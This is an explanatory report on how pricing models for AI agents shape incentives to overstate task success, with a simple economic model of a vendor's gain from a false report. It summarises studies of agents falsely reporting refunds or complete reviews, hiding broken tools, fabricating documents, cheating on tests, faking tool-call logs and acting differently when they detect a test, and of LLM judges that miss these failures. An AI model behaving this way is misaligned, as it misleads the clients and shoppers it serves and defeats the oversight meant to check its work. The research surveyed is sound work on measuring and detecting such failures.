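# How pricing models for AI agents affect the incentive to overstate task success

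## How are AI agents priced, and what counts as overstating success?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model and tools to carry out multi-step tasks. While a chatbot can explain how refunds work, an agent can look up a shopper's order, issue the refund and tell the shopper it has done so. Companies use agents to answer support lines, write code and process insurance claims. Sellers may charge by the amount of text the model processes, per employee, per step, or only when the task succeeds. Each pricing model gives the seller different reasons to report, or to let its software report, success that did not happen.

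The vendor is the company that sells the agent, the client is the person or organisation that pays for it, and the end user is the person it serves. When an airline buys a support agent, the airline is the client and the passenger is the end user. A freelance programmer who subscribes to a coding agent is both the client and the end user.

The agent tells the end user that the task is done. Its messages and actions also go into a log, usually on the vendor's systems. The vendor uses that log to compile the figures on the client's dashboard and, under some contracts, the invoice. The client therefore pays based on a log it did not make. The vendor may not know much more than what is in the log. In *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, Martin asked Prasad Raje, a product executive at the software company Salesforce, about an end user who closes the browser tab and goes to a competitor.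 Raje replied that Salesforce has "no visibility into why or what they do next".

### What the client pays for

Per-token pricing charges for the text a model reads and writes, whether or not the task succeeds. A token is a word or part of one. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for one of the strongest public models, lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. At those prices, an agent that reads 500,000 tokens and writes 50,000 on a job costs $6, less any discount for text it rereads.

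Per-seat pricing is a fixed fee for each person with access, regardless of use or results. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing*, for example, lists unmetered use of agents by employees at $125 per user per month. It also covers nearly every other pricing model.

Under per-action pricing, the client pays for each step an agent takes. Salesforce sells credits at $500 per 100,000, and a standard action uses 20 of them, or $0.10. In Salesforce's example, an agent that handles a "Where is my order?" enquiry takes two actions, one to identify the customer and one to retrieve the order, for a total of $0.20. The client still pays when an action fails, according to TNW's *OpenAI has started letting some customers pay only when the AI works*. Under per-conversation pricing, Salesforce charges a flat $2 for each conversation, regardless of how it ends.

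Under outcome-based pricing, the client pays only when the record shows that the agent achieved a result defined in the contract. In customer service, that result is a resolution, a conversation recorded as having solved the end user's problem. *Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) lists prices per resolution of $0.99 for Fin, the support agent of the software company Intercom, $1.50 for Zendesk's agents and $2 for Salesforce's Help Agent. Other vendors negotiate the price and the definition of the result with each client.

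Hybrid pricing combines two or more of these models, most often a seat fee and a charge for usage. For example, Salesforce offers a $5 monthly seat that gives an employee access to agents, but the client must also buy credits for whatever the agents do.

Suppose 1,000 customers ask where their order is. At Salesforce's list prices, the client pays about $200 if it is charged per action and $2,000 if it is charged per conversation. If it is charged per resolution, it pays $1,200 when the vendor records 600 resolutions and $1,400 when the vendor records 700. The vendor's count of its own successes determines the bill only under per-resolution pricing. Under the other two models, a claim of success can still influence whether the client renews or buys more.

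### The market in late 2026

Outcome pricing gets more attention than its market share would suggest. The investment firm ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) found that 23% of companies building AI products used it, up from 18% six months earlier, as reported in the survey's January edition, *2026 State of AI* (2026). Over the same period, consumption-based pricing, which covers tokens, credits and other measures of use, rose from 35% to 42%. Subscriptions remained the most common model at 57%, according to a summary of the results in the trade publication SaaStr (2026). These shares overlap because the average company uses 1.7 pricing models. For example, a vendor that sells most of its product by subscription but charges for one support agent per resolved case can count towards the 23%.

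The five-point rise could be due to chance. ICONIQ surveyed roughly 300 executives each time, and two random samples of that size would differ by that much fairly often (the gap is about 1.5 standard errors). Some respondents also work at companies ICONIQ has invested in. Vendors' own offers are better evidence of a shift. Salesforce added its per-resolution price after two earlier schemes, and HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, announced outcome pricing for its agents in April, according to the newsletter Growth Unhinged (2026).

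The consultancy Bain uses a stricter definition and finds a lower share. Among companies built around AI and older software firms adding an AI charge, only about 10% price by outcome. About 35% charge for effort, such as tokens or credits, and about 55% for output, meaning a finished piece of work. Bain counts a recommended sales lead as an output and a qualified lead as an outcome, because a vendor charging for output still gets paid if the work turns out to be worthless. Bain considers customer support the only field where outcome pricing is established, since both sides can observe a resolution and attribute it to the software. In marketing, the parties dispute who caused a sale, and in software engineering, nobody measures productivity consistently. Output charges, such as those for a completed document or an updated record, can also depend on a statement that the work is complete.

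Buyers say they want to pay for results, but most do not. HFS Research's *CX buyers want outcome-based pricing, yet their contracts still pay for effort* reports that 76% of the customer-service clients it surveyed and interviewed are open to paying by outcome or sharing the gains, but 5% have such a contract. In a separate HFS Research (2026) survey of 304 large companies, 72% were comfortable with outcome pricing for AI-led work, but 73% frequently used time-and-materials contracts, which pay for hours and expenses. Hybrid pricing is the usual compromise. In the Growth Unhinged survey of more than 230 software companies, 37% used it in spring 2026, and 25% said they had used it a year earlier.

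OpenAI's entry could make outcome-based pricing more common. In August 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reported that the company had begun letting some major customers pay only when its AI completes tasks such as support interactions. OpenAI has mostly sold its models by the token, so under this option it takes on the cost of failed attempts. The evidence for the offer is thin. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lets Some Customers Pay Only When AI Performs* notes that the original report cited one source, and TNW adds that OpenAI has not announced the arrangement and that the customers, prices and terms are unknown. The terms matter because OpenAI also sells agents for long, open-ended work, where it is much harder to judge whether a task is complete than it is for a support call.

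### The case for paying by outcome

The best-known advocate of outcome pricing is Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI and co-founded Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *How AI is Reinventing Software Business Models*, Taylor described Sierra's usual contract. The client pays a pre-negotiated rate when the agent resolves an issue by itself, and nothing when the agent has to pass the end user to a person. Taylor compared this to a salesperson's commission and called it paying "for a job well done". In July 2026, he predicted that corporate technology teams would turn their attention to outcome pricing within 12 months (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI chair says enterprise AI will shift from token costs to outcomes*).

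Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* points to a conflict in per-seat pricing. If a vendor sells a call centre both seats and an agent that works well, the call centre needs fewer seats and the vendor loses revenue. Sierra's *Outcomemaxxing* (2026) extends the point to consumption pricing, under which the vendor gains from more usage whether or not the usage achieves anything. Sierra argues that a vendor paid by the outcome gains from finishing the job and is free to change the model or method as cheaper ones appear. "Our incentives are aligned," the company wrote of itself and its clients. It concedes that the approach works only where the software acts with a high degree of autonomy and both sides can trace the result to it. For simpler work, such as greeting and routing callers, Sierra charges by the conversation.

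Economists would call the problem Taylor wants to fix moral hazard, meaning that a hired party can cut effort or quality because the payer cannot see what it does. Taylor gave Heath (2025) an example in *why the AI bubble feels like the dotcom boom*. On a large software installation, the consultants may be billing by the hour and the software company has already made its sale, so only the client cares whether the system ever works. Agents can increase the share of the work that the payer cannot see. ICONIQ describes a company that budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated workflow, but the cost passed $1.50 as its agents retried and corrected themselves. Yaron Schneider explains in *Per-Action Pricing Is Especially Bad for AI Agents*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, that the framework around an agent triggers many of its retries and tool calls, so the payer may have little way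 to predict how many there will be. The payer also cannot easily tell which of them the task needed.

Outcome pricing deals with hidden effort by making the vendor pay for it. Intercom, for example, charged $0.99 per resolution for Fin when it expected each one to cost $1.21, so it lost money on every success until its costs fell (Rike and Buchanan, 2026, *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing*). A vendor in that position has a strong reason to stop wasting tokens.

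The comparison with sales commission is weaker when the client can't see the results directly. An employer can check a sale against the money in its own bank account, but the evidence that a complaint was resolved is a transcript and a label, and the vendor commonly holds both. The vendor is paid when the record shows a success, whereas the client benefits when the end user's problem has gone away. Sierra's argument holds to the extent that these two events coincide. Sierra says it agrees on clear criteria with each client in advance, which settles what the parties will count but not whether the count is right. Morgan, in *Is Bret Taylor's Sierra Showing Salesforce How to Sell AI Agents?*, asks who decides whether a result was good enough to charge for.

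### Four ways to overstate success

Overstating success means reporting or recording more of it than the agent achieved. This commonly happens in four ways, none of which requires an intent to deceive. For example, a retailer's support agent might receive 1,000 requests in a week and solve 600 of them.

The plainest way to overstate success is to falsely report that a task is complete. In 50 of the unsolved cases, the agent tells the shopper that a refund is on its way, but the payment system shows no refund. If the vendor's log relies on the agent's own reports, it will show 650 successes. This can happen without anyone at the vendor lying or even knowing, since a language model can produce such a statement without being instructed to.

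A vendor can also count doubtful cases as successes. Suppose 100 of the week's shoppers leave the chat without saying whether they got what they came for. Some did and others gave up, but their transcripts can look alike. If the vendor records all 100 as resolved, its total includes the people who gave up. Similar practices are common. Martin reports that Salesforce bills for some conversations in which the customer stops replying. Such a default rule may just be a convenient way to close cases, because most satisfied customers leave without saying they are satisfied.

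Loosening the metric changes the standard for every case at once. Mitchell observes that many contact centres consider a problem solved only if the customer does not call back within 30 days, while the vendors' published definitions use a window of at most 72 hours. If a shopper returns with the same complaint on the fifth day, the case is a failure by the contact centre's standard and a success by the vendor's. Moving a contract from the longer window to the shorter one therefore raises the number of recorded successes, even though the agent has not improved. The billing department may have asked for the change because 30 days is a long time to hold an invoice open.

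Taking only easy cases is harder to recognise as overstatement, because every recorded success is real. Suppose the agent passes the 300 hardest requests straight to human staff and solves 580 of the other 700. Its success rate rises from 60% to 83%, although it now helps fewer shoppers. The vendor then overstates the agent's ability to handle the retailer's full workload. A flat price per resolution adds to the incentive to select easy cases, since the vendor earns as much from a password reset as from a complicated query that takes many more steps. But a careful engineer might route requests the same way so that a person deals with any that involve a bereavement or a large sum of money.

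## How often do AI agents report success they have not achieved?

A false success is an agent's claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows it is not, such as telling a shopper about a refund it never issued. Researchers have measured false or misleading reports in customer service, document review and everyday programming, at rates from 3% to 96%. Much of that spread comes from studies using different denominators. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, fails at 200 and reports 90 of the failures as successes. Its false claims amount to 9% of all tasks, 45% of failures and about 10% of the 890 reported successes. The last figure matters most to a client paying by outcome, because it is the share of the bill charged for tasks the agent did not complete.

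### Customer service

In customer service, a false success is fairly easy to prove, because a claimed refund can be checked against the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 recorded attempts at airline, retail and telecom tasks by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The recordings come from tau2-bench, a public test whose leaderboard Sierra hosts. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it and uses tools to change bookings or orders. A program then compares the final database with the result the task required.

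The agents failed 1,730 times. Advani sorted these failures with a program that searched each agent's last message for wording such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". The program found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures, in which the agent typically admitted that it could not do the task or passed the customer to a person. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of wording or neither. A human checked 200 of the clear cases and agreed with the program on 91.5% of them.

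In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely reported success in 45% to 48% of their failures (the paper also gives a range of 44% to 52%). Because the agents completed most of their tasks, these false reports occurred in about 10% of all attempts. If the agents also reported every real success, about one in nine of their reported successes was false. A client that paid for each reported success would then have spent roughly $115 of every $1,000 on failed tasks.

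In telecom, only 3% of failures were false successes. The simulated customer in those tasks can check the state of the system for itself, so a false claim is easier to expose. If that explains the low rate, it would matter to anyone writing a contract, but the evidence is 15 cases in one domain, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. Fixing a device also differs from refunding an order in other ways. Several of the search phrases concern refunds, bookings and orders, so the program may have missed some false claims about phones.

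GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, did so in 79%. Advani read that reasoning and found that it mostly consisted of arguments that the action should have worked, without any check of whether it had.

Advani's second set of results comes from AppWorld, a test built on simulated email, shopping and payment apps. The results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are of GPT-4o's generation. Among 1,879 failed tasks in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work, the agent reported success in 75.8%. Two of the four agent designs recorded a success every time they finished, whatever had happened, which is still useful to know when reading a vendor's completion figures. Advani had to exclude those two designs because their verdicts carried no information.

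### Why language-model judges missed false success

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the transcript and decide whether the agent did the job. Some outcome contracts also rely on this method. Advani tested five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 295 of the customer-service conversations. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence level, and Advani converted these into a score for the judge's confidence that the agent had failed.

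Advani measured each judge's skill by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. The best combination of judge and prompt, Sonnet 4.5 reading conversations with the agent's final message removed, scored 0.64. Sonnet scored 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

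Advani attributes the poor scores to confident language. Regardless of what had happened, the judges rated conversations that ended in wording like "successfully cancelled" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those that ended in an admission of failure. Real and false successes both end in confident language, so a judge that relies on it cannot tell them apart. Confident language is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because hiding the final message raised Sonnet's score only from 0.58 to 0.64. On AppWorld, where the judges saw a list of the agent's calls to other software and no closing message, the best score was 0.54. Advani thinks the judges there took a long list of calls as a sign that the work was done.

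Advani trained much simpler classifiers, which did better than the judges. They count words and pairs of words, then weight them by how well they separate false successes from real ones. Their AUROC was about 0.83 on tasks that were not in the training data. A client with time to review 10% of its conversations would find 72% of the false successes using a classifier and 13% using the best judge. Half of the conversations the classifier flagged would be false alarms.

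The comparison favours the classifiers, which had learned from labelled examples while the judges had none. When Advani trained the classifiers on airline conversations and tested them on retail ones, or the reverse, their AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70, only a little above the best judge. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain brought the simplest classifier back to 0.83. A client could collect that many examples but would first need to know which refunds were real. The test is also partly circular, because the labels come from phrases in the closing message, which the classifiers can read. When Advani hid that message, performance barely fell.

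The judges are also older models, and a newer one might well do better. But none of them could query the database. A judge with access to the retailer's payment records could check for a refund there instead of inferring it from the wording of a transcript.

### Unfinished reviews reported as complete

When an agent's product is a report, the client has no database entry to check. A client who pays for a security audit sees the findings but usually cannot tell which files the agent opened. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test for this situation. The paper defines an overclaim as a final report of work that the agent's activity record shows it did not do. The definition does not require intent, and an agent can overclaim even if its conclusions are right.

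Twelve models attempted five review tasks:

- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of a company's cloud configuration (100 files)
- a decision on whether payments software was ready for release (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a plan for a software team's next block of work (519 documents)

Each model tried each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers did not break any tools or pressure the agents. They asked each agent to state how it had scoped its review, and kept every collection small enough for the eight proprietary models to take in at once.

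A program measured coverage by searching the output of the agent's tools for lines of text that occur in only one file. One such line was enough to count the whole file as touched. The program also counted anything read by subagents, which are separate copies of the agent given part of the work. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the report from each incomplete run with the list of untouched files. It classified 52.8% of these reports as claiming a complete review, 27.5% as omitting the gap and 19.6% as disclosing it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs.

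In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proof files and reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments software. The claim was true, but compiling a module does not require reading it, and the agent never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 reported honestly that it had read 74 of the proofs line by line, and it described the unread ones as the main gap in its account.

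| Model | Touched every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |
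| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 have almost the same misleading rate, but Fable 5's misleading reports nearly always made an explicit false claim, whereas Grok-4.6's usually just omitted what it had skipped. A contract that penalised only false statements would therefore catch most of Fable 5's misleading reports and few of Grok-4.6's. It is debatable whether omissions should count as misleading, since a reviewer may reasonably work by sampling. Even with omissions excluded, 35.9% of all 1,140 runs ended in a false claim of a complete review.

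The researchers ran the Opus 4.8 judge eight times on every incomplete run, and it gave the same answer all eight times in 91.1% of cases. This shows that the judge was consistent but not that its answers were correct. Its task was also easier than that of Advani's judges, because the program had already identified which files the agent had skipped.

The choice of tasks is a bigger reservation. Simpler collections of files did not reliably produce overclaiming, so Smyth and colleagues enlarged them and spread the evidence across connected files. The rates therefore come from long, tedious reviews and would probably be lower for everyday work. The tasks were also developed mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which could have biased the comparison between vendors.

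To test whether the skipped files mattered, the researchers planted between one and four defects in each collection, such as full card numbers stored in a billing system. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, 1.8 times the 32.4% missed by agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, so overclaiming does not itself make an agent worse at finding defects. It harms the client by giving them no warning to look again.

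Using subagents made reviews more complete, but the reviews that remained incomplete were more likely to be misleading. In a further 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required the agent to use subagents or forbade it. Requiring them cut the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600, and the agents found 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. But the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The rise came from the Claude models, since the GPT models were already close to 100%. The total number of misleading reviews still fell from 276 to 183, so a client would be better off with subagents.

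### Broken tools and real coding sessions

OverclaimBench tasks are long but possible, whereas *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu et al., 2025) tested what agents do when they cannot succeed. It gave 11 models 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken file reader or a request to download a document that did not exist. On average, the agents failed to mention the problem in 62.5% of the tasks where they could not open the file. When the document did not exist, they fabricated one and passed it off as real in 45% of cases.

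Some of this concealment came from the instructions. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left the agent nowhere to write that the file would not open. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement for three of the models, the share of failures that went unreported fell from 87.5–95% to 47.5–72.5%. Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, though those three models still left 25–50% of failures unreported. Clients often ask for a fixed format so that they can feed an agent's answer into other software, and this may make false reports of success more likely.

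The models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. GPT-5 never hid that a document did not exist, which Guo and colleagues attribute to OpenAI's work on reducing deception, but it failed to mention a missing download tool in 72.5% of cases. The later GPT-5.6 models gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. Better behaviour with one kind of obstacle evidently does not guarantee honest reporting on tedious jobs.

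*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 real coding sessions that developers had made public, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find 16,118 episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of them, or about 18 episodes per 100 sessions, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by declaring success too early. For example, an agent might say that a deployment had succeeded when the developer's next message showed that it had not.

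This method can find a false report only if the developer noticed it and complained in the chat, so the true rate could be much higher. Under outcome pricing, the false reports that fool the developer are also the most likely to be billed. In episodes of all kinds where the log showed the ending, the agent corrected itself unprompted 3% of the time and needed the developer to object 91% of the time.

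Tang and colleagues found that misreporting grew as a share of all episodes over time, even as developers objected less often overall. But the growth is not statistically significant when agents built into code editors and agents that run in a terminal are analyzed separately. Terminal agents misreport more and became more common in the later data, so this shift could account for much of the growth.

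### Passing the check without doing the work

Clients can use automatic checks instead of relying on an agent's own report, but agents sometimes cheat to pass them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model succeeds at it half the time. The horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers neither number a robust measure of ability, but the gap indicates how much a count of passed checks can differ from a count of finished tasks.

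Agents can also tamper with the activity log. Smyth and colleagues describe METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a test. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The setting was unusual, and nothing suggests that such tampering is common in commercial work. But OverclaimBench and invoices based on activity logs both depend on those logs being accurate.

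### Newer models

AI companies publish a system card, a report on safety and performance, with each major model, and these cards now cover false claims of task completion. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

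According to Digital Applied (2026), the Fable 5 card puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6%, down from 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, however, Fable 5 gave a misleading report in 40 of its 100 runs. Both figures can be right because the tests differ, but a buyer who had seen only the card would not expect the higher one. The card also reviews 886 sessions inside Anthropic with Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises that review, which found that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

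Models released since then have improved in some respects. OpenAI reports in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That category covers more than false claims of completion, so false reports may not have fallen by the same proportion.

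Early signs are mixed for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's user guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, includes advice for when "a turn ends before the work is done". *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5, in tests that took a couple of days. But when it did cheat, it sometimes said its solution used different numbers from those in its code. The author tentatively thinks it overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5.

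These tests may also understate how often the model misbehaves in real work. In one of peralice's tests, adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but made little difference to Fable 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, awareness of being in a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how that awareness changes the model's behaviour. Until it says more, clients have reason to prefer spot checks on their own completed jobs to test scores.

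### Pressure on the agent and pay for the vendor

None of these studies varied how the vendor was paid. Smyth and colleagues ran ordinary commercial products with neutral instructions, and Advani analysed records from public tests. The agents reported false successes even though nobody would earn a fee for them. The results therefore give a baseline for false success reports that could occur under any pricing model, but they cannot show whether outcome pricing raises it.

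The studies that come closest to testing incentives put pressure on the agent. *DecepEval* (2026) found that agents deceived more under instructions that encouraged deception than under neutral instructions in all three of its tasks. In one coding example, the instructions urged the agent to report progress and warned that an honest report of unmodified code would bring an immediate penalty. The agent gave a deceptive report, but under neutral instructions it truthfully said that it had not delivered the work. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested nine models on 477 pressured tasks, each paired with a version without pressure. Deceptive reports were concentrated in tasks where the agent was following an order from someone in authority or where a tool or file was corrupted.

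Penalizing an agent for honestly reporting failure resembles a contract that pays only for success, but the contract binds the vendor, and the agent normally never sees it. The vendor would have to pass the pressure on to the agent, perhaps by instructing it to close as many cases as possible or by training the model on billing figures. *DecepEval* suggests what could happen if a vendor did this, but offers no evidence on how many do. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks under different contracts, let the vendors adjust its instructions, and compare the successes they billed or reported with those an outsider could verify.

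## When does it pay to report a failure as a success?

Suppose an AI support agent tries to issue a refund and fails. The vendor's system can report a failure or a success, and the vendor's income depends on which it reports. A simple model can compare the vendor's income from each report under each pricing model. It treats the vendor as choosing case by case, but in practice the vendor mostly chooses in advance, when it decides how much to spend on preventing false reports. If false reports bring in money, preventing them means losing that income as well as paying for engineers' time.

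### The vendor's gain from a false report

If the client doesn't discover a false report, the vendor collects any fee for success and keeps future business that an admitted failure would have put at risk. If the client does discover it, the vendor gets neither and also suffers a loss, such as a penalty or a cancelled contract. After an honest report, the client may order another attempt, on which the vendor makes a profit or a loss. The model needs six quantities:

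- d, the detection rate, is the share of false reports that the client discovers.
- p is the fee that a reported success triggers.
- R is the future revenue that the vendor protects by seeming to succeed.
- L is the vendor's loss if the client catches the false report.
- r is the chance that the client orders another attempt after an honest failure.
- π is the vendor's profit on that attempt.

On average, a false report earns the vendor (1 − d)(p + R) − dL, and an honest one earns rπ. The gain from reporting falsely, G, is the difference:

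G = (1 − d)(p + R) − dL − rπ

The cost of the failed attempt does not appear because the vendor has already spent that money.

Under per-token pricing, a reported success triggers no fee, so p is zero. The vendor bills for the text of each further attempt at a positive margin m. The gain from reporting a failure as a success is therefore (1 − d)R − dL − rm, where the term rm reflects the chance of a paid retry that the vendor gives up by hiding the failure.

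Per-seat pricing also makes p zero, but a retry brings in no money and costs the vendor c in computing, so π is −c. The gain from a false report is then (1 − d)R − dL + rc, where rc reflects the unpaid work the vendor avoids.

Under outcome-based pricing, p is positive. A retry succeeds with probability q, so π is qp − c, and the gain is (1 − d)(p + R) − dL − r(qp − c). This exceeds the per-seat gain by p(1 − d − rq). A false report earns the fee with probability 1 − d. An honest report leads to the fee with probability rq, because the client must order a retry and the retry must work. The fee therefore adds to the temptation to report falsely unless an honest report is at least as likely to lead to it. The temptation is greatest for tasks where clients rarely order a retry or retries rarely work.

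### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, although the $0.99 fee matches Intercom's price for a resolution by Fin. The example uses R = $0.10, L = $2, r = 0.5, m = $0.30, c = $0.20, p = $0.99 and q = 0.5. The table shows the vendor's gain from one false report at four detection rates.

| Detection rate | Per token | Per seat | Per outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −$0.05 | +$0.20 | +$0.94 |
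| 5% | −$0.16 | +$0.10 | +$0.79 |
| 20% | −$0.47 | −$0.22 | +$0.32 |
| 40% | −$0.89 | −$0.64 | −$0.29 |

At a 20% detection rate, the outcome vendor has an 80% chance of keeping $1.09 in fee and future revenue, which is worth about $0.87. Subtracting $0.40 for the risk of discovery and $0.15 for the retry it gives up leaves a gain of $0.32. The gain turns negative once the client catches about 31% of false reports. For the seat vendor, the threshold is just under 10%. The token vendor in this example loses money by reporting falsely even if nobody checks.

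Clients may struggle to catch 31% of false successes. Advani estimates that reviewing 10% of conversations would catch 13% of them with the best language-model judge and 72% with a word-counting classifier. At the invented prices, false reports would still pay with the judge but not with the classifier. Complaints from end users would raise the share caught with either method.

The signs in the table depend heavily on R. An R of ten cents might suit a routine request from a long-standing client, but a large contract may depend on the record of an agent on trial. At a 20% detection rate, the seat vendor gains from a false report once R exceeds about $0.38, and the token vendor once it exceeds about $0.69. Per-token pricing removes the fee for a false success, but the vendor still wants to look good.

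### What the model leaves out

The table applies the same detection rate to every contract, but a client that pays for each success has more reason to check. If that client catches 35% of false reports and a client with a seat licence catches 5%, the vendor paid per success loses $0.14 by reporting a failure as a success, while the vendor selling seats gains about $0.10. This reverses their order in the table.

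The loss L is also unlikely to stay fixed. A client that finds one falsely reported refund may check a year of invoices, so a vendor with thousands of false reports risks more on each one than a vendor with a single false report. The model also leaves out what happens after a retry. A successful retry would also protect future revenue, adding 2.5 cents to the honest side of the example, while a failed one would leave the vendor with the same choice again. Finally, G includes only the vendor's money, so it omits the harm to a shopper whose refund never comes and any reluctance the vendor has to lie.

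Another simplification is to treat the vendor and the agent as one party, when the vendor receives the money and the agent usually writes the report. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models an AI agent that itself earns a bonus in computing credits for each success it claims. If nobody verifies the claims, the agent does best by always reporting success, however small the bonus. Su's experiments give less reason to think that current models respond to promised rewards. In 240 runs with two models, wording about incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how many tasks the models completed. This result leaves open whether such wording affects how honestly models report their work.

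Su also shows that if a detected false claim never pays, the share of claims that are false and go undetected cannot exceed 1 − d, where d is the detection rate. This ceiling is a weak guarantee, since a 20% detection rate puts it at 80%. The share of the bill that is false can exceed the ceiling. Suppose an agent fails at 800 of 1,000 tasks and claims success on all of them, and the client strikes out half of the false claims. The ceiling is then 50%, but 400 of the 600 successes left on the bill (67%) are false.

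### Paying for the part of a job that the client can measure

Economists reached similar conclusions about human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) argued in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that many contracts pay a fixed amount, even when the payer has a good measure of results, because most jobs have several parts and the payer can measure only some of them. Rewarding a measured part draws the worker's attention away from the rest.

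Holmstrom and Milgrom use the example of a home renovation. The owner can easily see whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the job is worthless to the owner without some of that care, and that the builder can freely shift attention between parts of the job. With any bonus for finishing on time, however small, the builder then puts all of their attention into speed. A fixed price works better because the builder will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how the owner wants it divided.

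When the trade-off is less extreme, the best rate of pay for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the payer of a little more measured work and a little more unmeasured work. The fraction is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces, and it comes from the hired party's costs. Suppose an extra hour spent on speed is worth $20 to the owner but displaces half an hour of care worth $50 an hour. The owner loses $5 overall, so has no reason to pay for speed. If the hired party dislikes risk, a noisy measure reduces the best rate further.

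In customer service, the measured part of the job is the vendor's record of a resolution, and the unmeasured part is whether the end user's problem is solved. The comparison with the builder is imperfect because the case for a fixed price depends on a worker who will do some of the job without extra pay, whereas an agent costs its vendor money from the first token. Under a flat fee, the vendor's main reason to spend that money is to keep the client.

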